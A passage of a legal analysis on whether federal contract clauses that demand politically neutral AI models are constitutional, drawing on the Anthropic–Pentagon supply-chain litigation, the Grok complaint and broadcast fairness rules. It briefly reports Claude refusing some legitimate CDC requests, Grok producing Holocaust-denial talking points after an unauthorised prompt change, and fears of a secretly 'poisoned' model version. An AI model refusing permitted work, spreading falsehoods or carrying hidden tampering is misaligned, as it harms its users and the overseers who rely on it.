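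Moss issued a permanent injunction on 31 March 2026, and it still stood in July, when the ACLU of D.C.'s *National Public Radio v. Trump & Public Broadcasting System v. Trump* reported that the government had not appealed. The injunction's financial effect was limited because Congress had already withdrawn $1.1 billion from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Public Radio, Inc. v. Trump*, and the corporation had dissolved. NPR and PBS can still compete for grants from other agencies. Because the government did not appeal, no higher court has endorsed Moss's reasoning, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

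The AI order does much better on Moss's list. It names no company, applies to every vendor, and concerns the product the agency will use. But Moss also thought *Rust* and similar decisions depended on Congress's power to decide what public money is for, and no statute required agencies to buy ideologically neutral models. The government would probably reply that Congress lets agencies set requirements for the goods they buy, which is a fair answer for an office tool.

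A less prominent part of the NPR order is more worrying for vendors. Trump told agencies that could not immediately end their agreements with the broadcasters to look for breaches of the terms. Moss did not rule on that instruction because the parties had said little about it, but it shows how an official might use a loosely worded neutrality clause against a developer he already disliked. The developer could argue, under *Umbehr*, that the alleged breach was a pretext. It would need evidence of the official's motive, and most officials reveal less about their motives than the White House did about NPR.

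### Three ways to make a model comply

How a developer complies with a neutrality clause partly determines whether the clause affects only the funded programme. Suppose a developer has deliberately trained its public chatbot to defend abortion rights, and an agency wants a model that doesn't take sides.

The easiest solution is to add a system prompt to the copy that federal employees use, which leaves the public chatbot unchanged. This closely resembles the separate projects in *Rust*. Even an instruction to favour the agency's own policy would probably be constitutional, because the agency would be directing a tool it had bought for its own work.

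Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who considers the order probably constitutional, relies heavily on this separation. In the podcast *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025), he said that a company can sell different system prompts to different customers at fairly low cost, and may still sell "WokeGPT" to anyone else. He thought the government was allowed to have a view about which model was most useful for its own purposes.

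But a prompt doesn't remove a lean that the model acquired in post-training, and the lean may return in a long conversation or on an unusual question. The developer could instead make a separate copy and train it further for the agency. That costs more, because someone has to test the copy and repeat the work for each new version. But the clinics in *Rust* also had to pay for separate premises and records, and the Court accepted this. Anthropic has offered separate models, called Claude Gov, to national security agencies since 2025, so the arrangement is realistic for a large developer, though a small one may not be able to afford it.

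The constitutional risk is greatest if the developer has only one model and the contract governs how it trains that model. Everyone who uses the model would then get answers shaped by the government's condition. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) warned of this outcome, giving the example of a student who asks ChatGPT about climate change and gets much the same answer as an Environmental Protection Agency employee.

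An older broadcasting case helps the developer. Congress had banned public stations that took federal grants from broadcasting editorials. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), the Supreme Court struck down the ban, partly because a station that got only 1% of its income from the grants could not editorialise even with its own money. A developer that earned 1% of its revenue from federal sales could make a similar complaint if the contract controlled what its only model said.

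The government would reply that the developer made a business decision to sell every customer the same model, just as a carmaker might decide to fit every car with a safety feature that the government wants only on official ones. This is a good reply when a separate prompt or version is practical. It is much weaker if the contract rules out separate versions, or if one would cost the developer more than the government would ever pay.

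Rozenshtein accepted that a large effect on public models could support a First Amendment argument, but he doubted there would be one, because a developer has limited control over what a model absorbs from a vast amount of text. That argument is about initial training, however. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, replied that she had seen the First Amendment concerns raised about alignment and fine-tuning, where developers build in values. Her point seems stronger, since companies decide during post-training how their models should handle abortion. Both made these predictions days after Trump signed the order, and the Brennan Center acknowledged that it was too early to say how companies would comply.

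### Reading "shall not intentionally encode"

The order's rule that developers "shall not intentionally encode" partisan judgments into "an LLM's outputs" is easiest to apply to a system prompt. The developer writes the prompt deliberately, an official can read it, and it affects only one copy of the model.

The sentence is harder to apply to a separately tuned version, because the copy inherits the original model's training. In the abortion example, the developer intentionally encoded a judgment in the original and then trained the copy to stop expressing it. Trump's sentence is about "outputs", so a copy that no longer takes sides should comply. But he also told agencies to buy only models "developed in accordance with" the principles, and a strict official could reject the copy because of how the developer trained the original. That would put pressure on the developer to change its public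 chatbot. A court would have good reason to prefer the reading based on outputs, because judges generally try to interpret rules in ways that avoid constitutional problems.

The sentence has no obvious limit when it is applied to the only model a developer sells, because it addresses "developers" and mentions "an LLM" rather than the government's copy of one. As part of an order about purchases, it only describes which models an agency may buy, though on its own it sounds like a rule for the whole industry.

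The administration's AI Action Plan, from the same day, used broader wording. Axios reported that it recommended contracts only with developers "who ensure that their systems are objective". An agency could read this as a recommendation to refuse a neutral model from a company that sold a slanted one to the public. That would be a condition on the company rather than the product, and would probably be unconstitutional for much the same reason as the pledge about prostitution. Rozenshtein recalled that people had feared such a rule before Trump signed the order, but stressed that the order did not contain it.

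GSA's clause calls for reasonable efforts in both training and configuring a model, but a vendor could argue that configuring the government's copy is enough. GSA could settle this by adding a sentence stating that a vendor may comply through a prompt or version that only the government uses, and that the contract places no conditions on the vendor's other products.

Much of what agencies demand is information rather than a change to the model. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court has allowed governments to require businesses to disclose information about their products or services if it is factual and uncontroversial and the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest. Rozenshtein thought a duty to reveal a system prompt would pass this test even if a general law imposed it, because the prompt is just text. A list of a model's "known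 political biases", which GSA requested in March, is less straightforward because the vendor has to decide what counts as a bias. Still, the government has an obvious interest in knowing what it is buying.

### Vague words and heavy penalties

A condition can stay within the funded programme and still be unconstitutionally vague. The Constitution requires laws to give people fair notice of what they prohibit, partly because officials can use vague laws to target people they dislike. Judges apply this requirement most strictly to criminal laws and rules that affect speech.

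Courts are more forgiving of vague wording when the government is handing out money. In 1990, after a public row over provocative art, Congress told the National Endowment for the Arts to consider "general standards of decency" and respect for Americans' diverse beliefs when it judged grant applications. Karen Finley and three other performance artists challenged the provision. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld it 8–1. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor conceded that the wording was opaque and might be too vague for a criminal law. But arts grants already depended on judgments about "excellence", and she thought imprecision did less harm when the government acted as a patron.

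O'Connor's reasoning easily covers an agency that compares bids and prefers the model it considers more objective, but less clearly covers one that enforces a clause after the vendor has signed. The provision in *Finley* only told officials to consider decency, and an artist who misjudged it lost no more than the chance of a grant. A vendor that misjudges "objectivity" risks termination, decommissioning costs and possibly a fraud case. O'Connor also warned that the government may not use subjective criteria to penalise disfavoured views.

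Termination by itself probably doesn't change the result. The vendor agreed to the words and could have asked what they meant before bidding. Contracts often use terms like "reasonable" and "good faith", and judges routinely interpret them, often against the party that wrote them when the meaning is unclear.

With fraud liability, the government is punishing the vendor rather than managing a purchase. Fraud requires that the vendor acted knowingly, so most cases based on an official's impression that some answers leaned left would fail. A case against a vendor that hid a test result would be much easier to defend as fair, because the vendor would know it had lied.

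By these standards, GSA's promise of reasonable efforts would probably survive a vagueness challenge. The Energy Department's clause is more open to one because it makes a broad neutrality duty material, but its notice and repair period makes unfair surprise less likely.

The danger of arbitrary enforcement is real. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) describes letters that Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He accused their chatbots of disregarding "objective historical facts" because they had ranked Trump last when asked to rate five presidents on antisemitism. Such a ranking is largely an opinion. A contracting officer who thought like Bailey could treat an opinion he disagreed with as a factual error, and a contractual duty to be "objective" would do little to stop him.

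### The fights over DEI certificates

The closest test of these enforcement powers comes from another Trump order, which told agencies in January 2025 to add two terms to every contract and grant. Recipients had to certify that they ran no DEI programmes that violated antidiscrimination law, and agree that compliance was material under the False Claims Act. Like a neutrality clause, these terms exposed recipients to a possible fraud case over a disputed idea.

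Trial judges disagreed about it. A Maryland judge blocked the certification nationwide in February 2025. The Fourth Circuit suspended his ruling within a month and threw it out in February 2026. An Illinois judge also thought the certification probably violated the First Amendment. But he decided that a separate instruction to end "equity-related" grants and contracts was not too vague and probably did not violate the First Amendment.

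In Washington, Judge Timothy Kelly refused to block any of the provisions before him. He rejected the claims he considered on their merits mainly because the government does not have to subsidise the exercise of a constitutional right and nobody has a right to break antidiscrimination law. The government sent his opinion to a California court with the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025).

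Kelly also stressed that the plaintiffs had challenged the orders as written rather than a particular use of them. Judge Pamela Harris of the Fourth Circuit had made a similar point when her court suspended the Maryland ruling. She wrote that nothing in the text made all DEI work illegal, but she left room for challenges to officials who exceeded it. A developer that sued over a neutrality clause before anyone had enforced it would probably face the same difficulty. It would have a better case after an agency had cancelled a purchase over particular answers the model gave.

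The developer would also have one advantage over the people who challenged the certification, because the government could defend the certification with decades of antidiscrimination law, which already bound everyone who signed it. There is no comparable body of law on what makes a chatbot's answer partisan.

Trump wrote a narrower rule for contractors in March 2026. Koses (2026) gave GSA's staff the resulting clause in *Supplement to the FAR Class Deviations*. The clause prohibits "racially discriminatory DEI activities", defined as treating people differently because of race or ethnicity in areas such as hiring, contracting and training. The duty applies "in connection with the performance of work under this contract", so a company can still praise DEI in its advertisements.

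If a company breaches the clause, the government can still end the contract, bar the company from future ones, and treat the breach as material to payment. Contracting officers had to make every effort to add the clause to existing contracts by 24 July 2026. If a contractor refused, the officers were to consider whether to terminate the contract.

Attorneys general from 19 states and Washington, D.C., have sued to block the March order, according to Law360's *States Say Trump's DEI Rule For Contractors Is Unclear, Illegal*. It is unclear whether a judge has ruled on their claims. Whatever happens to the suit, people who draft AI clauses could learn from the order's wording. Unlike the phrase "ideological dogmas," it describes conduct that an official can look for and limits the duty to the contract's own work.

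### Ordinary shopping or viewpoint discrimination?

R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, thought the AI order was unlikely to conflict with the First Amendment because it doesn't directly regulate how companies make or use models. But R Street warned that letting the government define "ideological bias", even for contracts, could set a dangerous precedent. Each new administration could target a different kind of speech.

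Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the order unconstitutional. In a letter quoted in *Trump's order to make chatbots anti-woke is unconstitutional, senator says*, he argued that Republicans were using state power to pressure companies into adopting political viewpoints, and that Trump had created "significant financial incentives" to keep chatbots from upsetting his administration. The second argument is too broad, since every large purchase creates a financial incentive. After *Rust*, a court would ask whether the incentive reached beyond the product the government was buying.

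Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in a news report carried by Jewish World Review that the order was not neutral because it ruled out some left-leaning views but no right-leaning ones. He thought imposing the order's point of view on private companies' tools could risk a First Amendment challenge, depending on how officials implemented it. The Brennan Center likewise saw the main risk in what officials might do, such as threatening a company's contracts after a chatbot's answer went viral.

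Mark Lemley, who wrote about AI output with Eugene Volokh and Peter Henderson, told TechCrunch that the order was meant as viewpoint discrimination, because the government had just signed a contract for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had recently called itself "MechaHitler" after a change to its instructions. But the contract is weaker evidence of intent because, as the Brennan Center noted, the Pentagon made agreements that July with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Lemley would have a much stronger case if an agency dropped a model for leaning left and kept another that leaned equally far right on the same test.

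These disagreements are narrower than they sound. Rozenshtein and R Street are probably right about a model that only federal employees use, even though the order's wording is one-sided. *Rust* allowed the government to fund advice on one side of the abortion debate, so the government can very likely buy a research assistant that avoids DEI vocabulary. The critics' argument is strong when officials punish a company for what its public chatbot says, or write a contract that the company can satisfy only by changing that chatbot. Even a clause that treated both political sides alike would be unconstitutional if it controlled what a company says to people outside the government.

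Rozenshtein doubted that anyone would bring such a case, because a large AI company would not want to sue a customer from which it hoped to win an enormous contract. The Brennan Center also thought fear of retaliation might be enough to make companies comply. Anthropic did sue the government in 2026, but its dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military could use its model, not about the model's politics.

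## What have disputes between the government and model vendors shown?

In February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, which he called a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". His order on neutral AI had used the same vocabulary, but this time he and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth objected to the limits Anthropic placed on military use of its model, Claude, and to how the company had argued for them. Neither accused Claude of slanted answers. The resulting lawsuits show how judges decide whether officials dropped a vendor for a legitimate reason or to punish it for speaking, although the judges did not interpret a neutrality clause.

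### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

The two sides agree on most of the facts, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Military and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed them some uses it forbade other customers, including offensive cyber operations, but it ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the limits by technical means.

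The Pentagon accepted this arrangement for about two years and gave Anthropic a top secret clearance. Then, in autumn 2025, it asked the company to drop every limit and allow "all lawful uses". In January, Hegseth made a similar term mandatory for the department's AI contracts, in the same strategy that called for benchmarks of model objectivity. (GSA put an "any lawful purpose" licence in its March draft clause and later dropped it.)

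Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave up most of the limits but kept those two. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The private emails stayed polite while the public argument grew. Amodei wrote a long essay on the dangers of AI in surveillance and weapons, and discussed them with the New York Times. On 24 February, Hegseth told him to accept the new term by 5 p.m. on 27 February or the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that can shut a company out of defence work. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

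Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. Trump announced his ban the next afternoon, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On 2 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, wrote the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The formal letter reached Anthropic the same day.

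### The government's defence

The government argued that it had rejected a supplier's terms and protected its systems, not punished anyone for speaking. This argument has some force, because an army that relies on a model during an operation has good reason to worry about a vendor that reserves a say over lawful uses. Michael said Anthropic had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company for permission for any exception to a limit.

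He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press accounts linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

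Joel Thayer defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute. He thought Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that a vendor creates by keeping control over lawful military uses.

Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude; the case was about what else officials had done. In her preliminary injunction of 26 March, Lin (2026) wrote that the Pentagon did not have to use Anthropic's products and could switch to other providers by lawful means.

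### How Lin applied the retaliation test

A company that accuses the government of retaliation must prove that:

- the First Amendment protected what it said or did;
- the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking;
- the protected speech was a substantial motivating factor in that response.

If the company proves all this, the government can still win by showing that it *would* have done the same thing anyway, not just that it *could* have.

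The government said the dispute involved only a contract negotiation and no protected speech. Lin answered that Amodei had been debating the proper limits on military AI, a matter of great public concern, and that people do not lose their protection because they are also negotiating. The government did not contest the second point. More than a hundred corporate customers had contacted Anthropic with worries, and the company expected the measures to cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

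The remaining question was motive, on which Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words. Hegseth had complained of Anthropic's "arrogance", its "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Michael's four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, listed Anthropic's growing hostility "through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen. The timing was also evidence of motive, since Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute became public, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's statement.

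Officials had also acted as though they did not fear sabotage. Lin cited the threat to treat Anthropic as essential, Michael's friendly email, and White House talks in April about working together on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

The government's explanation also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. After Anthropic provided evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, the government argued instead that a future version might arrive secretly "poisoned". Michael's memo had also mentioned "hidden biases". But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why those tests would miss a bias.

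The government's best reply was that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin gave two main reasons for rejecting this. The first, which is fairly persuasive, was that the Pentagon had accepted the limits for two years without complaint. The second was that the government now claimed to fear tampering whatever the contract said, so agreeing to the new term would not have prevented the designation. This reason is weaker, because Hegseth had threatened the designation specifically if Anthropic refused the term.

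Judges give the government more leeway when it acts as an employer or a customer, as in *Umbehr*. Lin thought this leeway did not cover a government-wide ban and a boycott, which go far beyond ending a contract. She also thought Anthropic would win even if the leeway applied. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, but Lin answered that it plainly would.

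On 27 August the judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial. She also found that officials had denied the company fair notice and had misused the statute behind the designation.

### Why the appeals court disagreed

AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* suggests that the courts reached different results partly because Hegseth had used two statutes. Lin reviewed a designation under one, a defence procurement law. Congress assigned challenges under the other, a 2018 law on supply chain security, to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

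In April, three D.C. Circuit judges declined to suspend the second designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the same judges ruled 2–1 for the government.

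Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. But he found that this advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Bot Mutiny reports that he concluded the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI.

The two judges were partly discussing different speech. Katsas contrasted the refusal with Anthropic's general support for regulation, whereas Lin focused on its public criticism of the Pentagon's demand. Katsas's explanation fits Hegseth's ultimatum well but is harder to reconcile with Michael's memo, in which Michael counted the company's statements to the press against it. Katsas was also reviewing only the second designation, not Trump's ban on civilian agencies or Hegseth's boycott, which are both much harder to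 defend as ordinary purchasing.

The statutes also differ. The statute before Lin concerns an "adversary" who may "sabotage" a system, and she read it as aimed at covert acts rather than open disagreement about contract terms. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, and Katsas held that no bad motive is necessary. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" had to involve deception, since Congress had listed it alongside words like "sabotage". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

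Her warning matters for neutrality because every developer shapes its model through training. On Katsas's reading, a tendency to refuse certain requests might count as manipulation that denies the model's function. The Pentagon could then exclude the vendor on security grounds without proving that the vendor breached a neutrality clause or giving it time to fix the breach. The law would be harder to apply to a political slant, because a slanted model still works.

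### Where the two cases stand

In August, Lin set aside the first designation and Hegseth's boycott, and ruled that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction against most of the agencies it had sued. The government had appealed her preliminary injunction in April, but both sides asked to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August decision.

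The second designation is still in force, so Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

The court had not yet announced a decision on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, he cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

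### What a vendor could take from the rulings

Neither court decided whether the government may demand a change in what a model says. Anthropic had also alleged viewpoint discrimination, but Lin did not rule on that claim because the retaliation claim was enough.

*Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, March 2026) argued that refusing a contract term is not speech, even when the company refuses on principle. This supports the distinction Katsas later drew. But the article made an exception for companies that the government requires to create custom expression. The Supreme Court protected a website designer from such a requirement in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). The article also noted that a language model is in a sense built out of expression.

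Anthropic did not make that argument. A developer resisting a neutrality clause would have more reason to make it, because the clause would concern the model's words rather than how soldiers use the model. The developer would still have to show that the government had done more than buy from another vendor.

Alan Rozenshtein thinks Trump's order on neutral AI is probably constitutional. According to the Clearinghouse's docket, he also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. These positions are consistent because an agency can be free to choose a neutral model without having the right to ruin a company whose model it rejects.

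The rulings are most useful as a guide to evidence of motive. Suppose an agency ends a contract over a slanted chatbot a week after the developer's chief executive attacks the president on television. The developer would want to know whether officials had tolerated the same answers before the interview, and whether they had tested the model or only asserted that it was biased. The extent of the punishment would also matter because, unlike cancelling one order, telling every agency to shun the company doesn't look like a purchasing decision.

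Where officials make hostile remarks also matters. Lin distinguished Anthropic's case from a 2026 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, on an executive order affecting federal unions. In the union case, the hostile remarks appeared in talking points that accompanied the order, and the judges thought the government would have issued the order anyway. Trump and Hegseth made their remarks in the announcements that punished Anthropic. By that standard, an adviser's complaint about "woke AI" on a press call would help a vendor's case much less than a termination letter that criticised its executives' interviews.

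An ordinary fault can also be held against a vendor later. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. The government's lawyers later repeatedly cited the episode as a reason for distrust, but Lin saw no sign that the CDC had suspected bad faith or disliked the solution. A vendor with written records of how it fixed a slanted model would be similarly well placed to answer such a claim.

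In *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight*, Simona Grossi (2026), a law professor who filed a brief for Anthropic, argues that judges should go further. Grossi would require officials to point to a law that clearly authorises any measure burdening speech. If a company showed that it depended on the government and pointed to suspicious timing or statements, officials would have to prove they had a legitimate reason for acting. This second requirement is close to the test Lin applied. Grossi would also have courts presume that action against a language model's developer distorts public debate. That presumption would need a firm exception for ordinary purchases, or an agency could struggle to drop a model that performed badly. Grossi does accept that the government may reject a company's terms and buy from someone else.

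### The complaint about Grok

The clearest public accusation that a vendor's model breaches the neutrality order came from a coalition of civil society groups, which warned OMB against buying or using xAI's Grok on those grounds. Merve Hickok (2026) described the complaint in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*. Her own organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had joined it. The groups cited Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, its apparent scepticism about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and its use of Holocaust deniers' talking points.

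These answers would be strong evidence of a breach if they came from a model that an agency had bought, because the order requires historical accuracy and the Holocaust's death toll is a historical fact rather than a political opinion. But the groups' examples do not show how the government's version of Grok behaves. Hickok acknowledged that the public cannot see what government versions contain or how they perform in testing.

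Intent also complicates these disputes. In May 2025, xAI blamed the South Africa answers on an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. If that is right, xAI could say it had not intentionally encoded a partisan judgment, but the answers would still fail the truth-seeking principle, which does not depend on intent.

xAI's formal disclosures added little. The company released Grok 4 without a system card. According to Hickok, xAI acknowledged political bias in the model card it published later but gave no meaningful detail about reducing it, and the card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". Vought told agencies to collect these kinds of documents.

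Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a Senate subcommittee that vendors face "pretty harsh" repercussions for selling the government a model that "isn't truth seeking and accurate". Hickok wrote in March 2026 that the administration had taken no such action and had kept expanding its use of Grok. The Pentagon offers Grok on GenAI.mil, which is open to more than three million military and civilian staff.

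### Has anyone enforced the principles?

Neither Hickok's account nor Harper's October report on the Pentagon's templates mentions a warning, suspension or termination under the Unbiased AI Principles. There may be cases that neither of them knew about, such as a private warning from an agency to a vendor. Hickok points out that users' reports of bad outputs usually go to the vendor, which decides whether to change anything. A complaint can therefore leave no public record, whether or not the vendor makes a correction.

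Agencies have also had little time to enforce neutrality terms. GSA's clause and the Pentagon's contract language both date from October 2026. Older agreements may contain no neutrality term, because Vought told agencies to amend them only where practicable. xAI signed an 18-month agreement for Grok in September 2025, so it could run without such a term until about March 2027, when an extension would raise the question of adding one. Hickok called the "where practicable" exception a massive loophole and wanted agencies to review every existing contract.

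It is therefore too early to say that officials enforce the principles selectively. The government punished Anthropic over other matters, so its treatment is a poor comparison with xAI's. The order also does not give the groups that complained about Grok a right to sue.

The government's treatment of Grok could become important evidence in a later case. The first vendor to lose a contract over a left-wing slant would ask why officials had kept buying Grok after the coalition's warning. If accused of fraud, the vendor could also cite those purchases to dispute materiality under the *Escobar* test. The government could answer that it had tested its own version of Grok and had not found the problem the coalition had warned about, but it would need to produce the results.

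## Have other neutrality rules been made enforceable?

No agency is known to have punished a vendor under the Unbiased AI Principles, but American officials have applied other neutrality rules to broadcasters since the 1920s. Congress has also written several for the government's own staff and publications. Some of these rules have led to fines and firings, but judges have refused to enforce others.

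### The fairness doctrine

Until 1987, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) applied the fairness doctrine to radio and television stations. A station had to cover important public controversies and give opposing views a reasonable chance to be heard. It had to balance its output as a whole, not each programme, and it could usually choose who spoke for the other side. The FCC acted on complaints. The D.C. Circuit held in *National Broadcasting Company, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1975) that the FCC had to accept a station's editorial judgment unless the station had been unreasonable or acted in bad faith, but the court later vacated that ruling as moot.

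Two narrower rules gave stations less choice. A station that broadcast an attack on someone's honesty or character while discussing a public controversy had a week to notify that person and offer time to reply. A station that endorsed a candidate in an editorial had 24 hours to offer the candidate's rivals time to reply.

The leading case began with a 15-minute broadcast in November 1964. The Reverend Billy James Hargis told listeners of a Pennsylvania station that Fred Cook, who had written a book attacking the politician Barry Goldwater, had lost a newspaper job for making false charges. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ordered it to comply. A lawyer told the US Supreme Court at oral argument that the FCC and the lower court had considered the truth of Hargis's claims irrelevant. The FCC only had to show that the station had broadcast a personal attack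 and had not offered a reply.

In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the US Supreme Court upheld the order and both narrower rules, mainly because far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies. The Court also rejected the argument that the rules were too vague, because past FCC rulings had made the rules more precise and the FCC had said it would not punish stations in new kinds of cases without warning. But the Court left room to reconsider if the doctrine turned out to reduce coverage of controversial issues.

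The FCC later decided that it did. In 1982, a television station in Syracuse, New York, ran advertisements calling a nuclear power plant a "sound investment", and two years later the FCC ruled that the station had not given viewers the other side. Goodale wrote in *End of Fairness At the FTC?* that this was the only such violation the FCC had found since 1979. The station challenged the ruling, and in 1987 the FCC abandoned the doctrine.

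The D.C. Circuit upheld that decision as a reasonable policy choice in *Syracuse Peace Council v. Federal Communications Commission* (1989), without deciding whether the doctrine was constitutional. The FCC had found that stations avoided controversy because covering it could lead to complaints, legal costs and demands for free airtime. For example, after one group warned stations that it would demand reply time if they accepted advertisements on a disputed issue, more than two-thirds of them refused to sell any. The FCC also worried that the doctrine could favour established opinions, because stations only had to include "major" viewpoints and officials had to judge which ones those were.

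Much of the FCC's evidence came from a broadcasters' trade association, and the D.C. Circuit agreed that it was anecdotal. The judges also doubted that anyone could tell whether the doctrine had improved coverage overall, because there was no standard for judging its quality. "The definitional problems alone are staggering," they wrote. Still, the evidence suggests that a neutrality rule can change what people say even if officials almost never find a violation.

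The two narrower rules lasted longer only because the commissioners could not agree to repeal them. The *Joint Statement of Commissioners Powell and Furchtgott-Roth* (1998) objected that the rules had lost their legal basis more than a decade earlier. The D.C. Circuit ordered the FCC to repeal them in 2000.

### "Objectivity and balance" on public television

Congress gave public broadcasting a duty that sounded stricter. In 1967 it created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting to help pay for programmes and required "strict adherence to objectivity and balance" in any that were controversial, but it defined neither objectivity nor balance. A pressure group called Accuracy in Media asked the FCC to act, complaining that two PBS programmes, one on sex education and one on criminal justice, broke this duty.

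Chief Judge David Bazelon (1975), in *Accuracy in Media, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, ruled that the FCC had no power to enforce the duty. Congress had deliberately kept officials away from programme-making and left supervision to the corporation's directors and to itself. Bazelon described the duty as a set of goals and "not a substantive standard, legally enforceable by agency or courts."

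He worried that any other reading might be unconstitutional. If every programme had to be balanced, officials would have to watch stations much more closely, and the word "objective" might lead the FCC to investigate whether programmes were accurate, which it had mostly avoided. The directors therefore judged their own organisation's objectivity, and Congress could punish them only by cutting their budget. It did so in 2025, separately from the president's order against NPR and PBS.

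GSA's clause also calls for "objectivity" without defining it. A vendor could cite Bazelon to argue that the word only states a goal. But he was interpreting a statute meant to protect broadcasters from officials, while a vendor has signed a contract promising reasonable efforts. A judge would be more willing to give the word some meaning in a contract, though probably not a very demanding one.

### How Ofcom decides what is "due"

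Britain has enforced a broad impartiality rule for broadcasters for much longer than the United States has had one for language models. The UK Parliament's *Communications Act 2003* requires Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, to set standards that include impartial news. Ofcom's Broadcasting Code sets two separate duties for broadcasters, who must report news with "due accuracy" and present it with "due impartiality".

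Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) define accuracy as getting the facts right and impartiality as not favouring one side over another. In the phrase "due impartiality", "due" means adequate or appropriate to the subject and the type of programme, so a broadcaster doesn't have to give every view equal time. Ofcom also considers what the audience expects and whether the broadcaster has made its approach clear. The guidance suggests ways to comply, such as interviewing people who disagree, having the presenter challenge a guest, or summarising a missing view. It also lists Ofcom's past decisions, so a broadcaster can look for a similar case.

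One of these disputes reached judgment on 4 December 2026. In February 2024, the channel GB News broadcast a live, hour-long programme in which a studio audience questioned Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. A research company had chosen the audience from undecided voters in County Durham (Tettenborn, 2024, *Ofcom's contempt for GB News viewers*). The programme drew 547 complaints, according to Ofcom's *Peoples Forum, GB News, 12 February 2024* (2024).

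Ofcom first found that the government's record in the run-up to a general election was a matter of major political controversy, so stricter rules applied. GB News had to include "an appropriately wide range of significant views", either in the programme or in "clearly linked and timely programmes".

Ofcom then looked for those views. GB News had not known what the audience would ask and had decided that the presenter would not challenge Sunak's answers. It also had no agreed follow-up programme where viewers would hear from other parties. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Ofcom called the channel's approach to compliance "wholly insufficient".

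Ofcom (2024) announced the breach in May. After letting GB News argue about the penalty in writing and in person, it fined the channel £100,000 in October and told it to broadcast a statement of the findings. The maximum fine was £250,000 or 5% of the channel's relevant revenue, whichever was greater.

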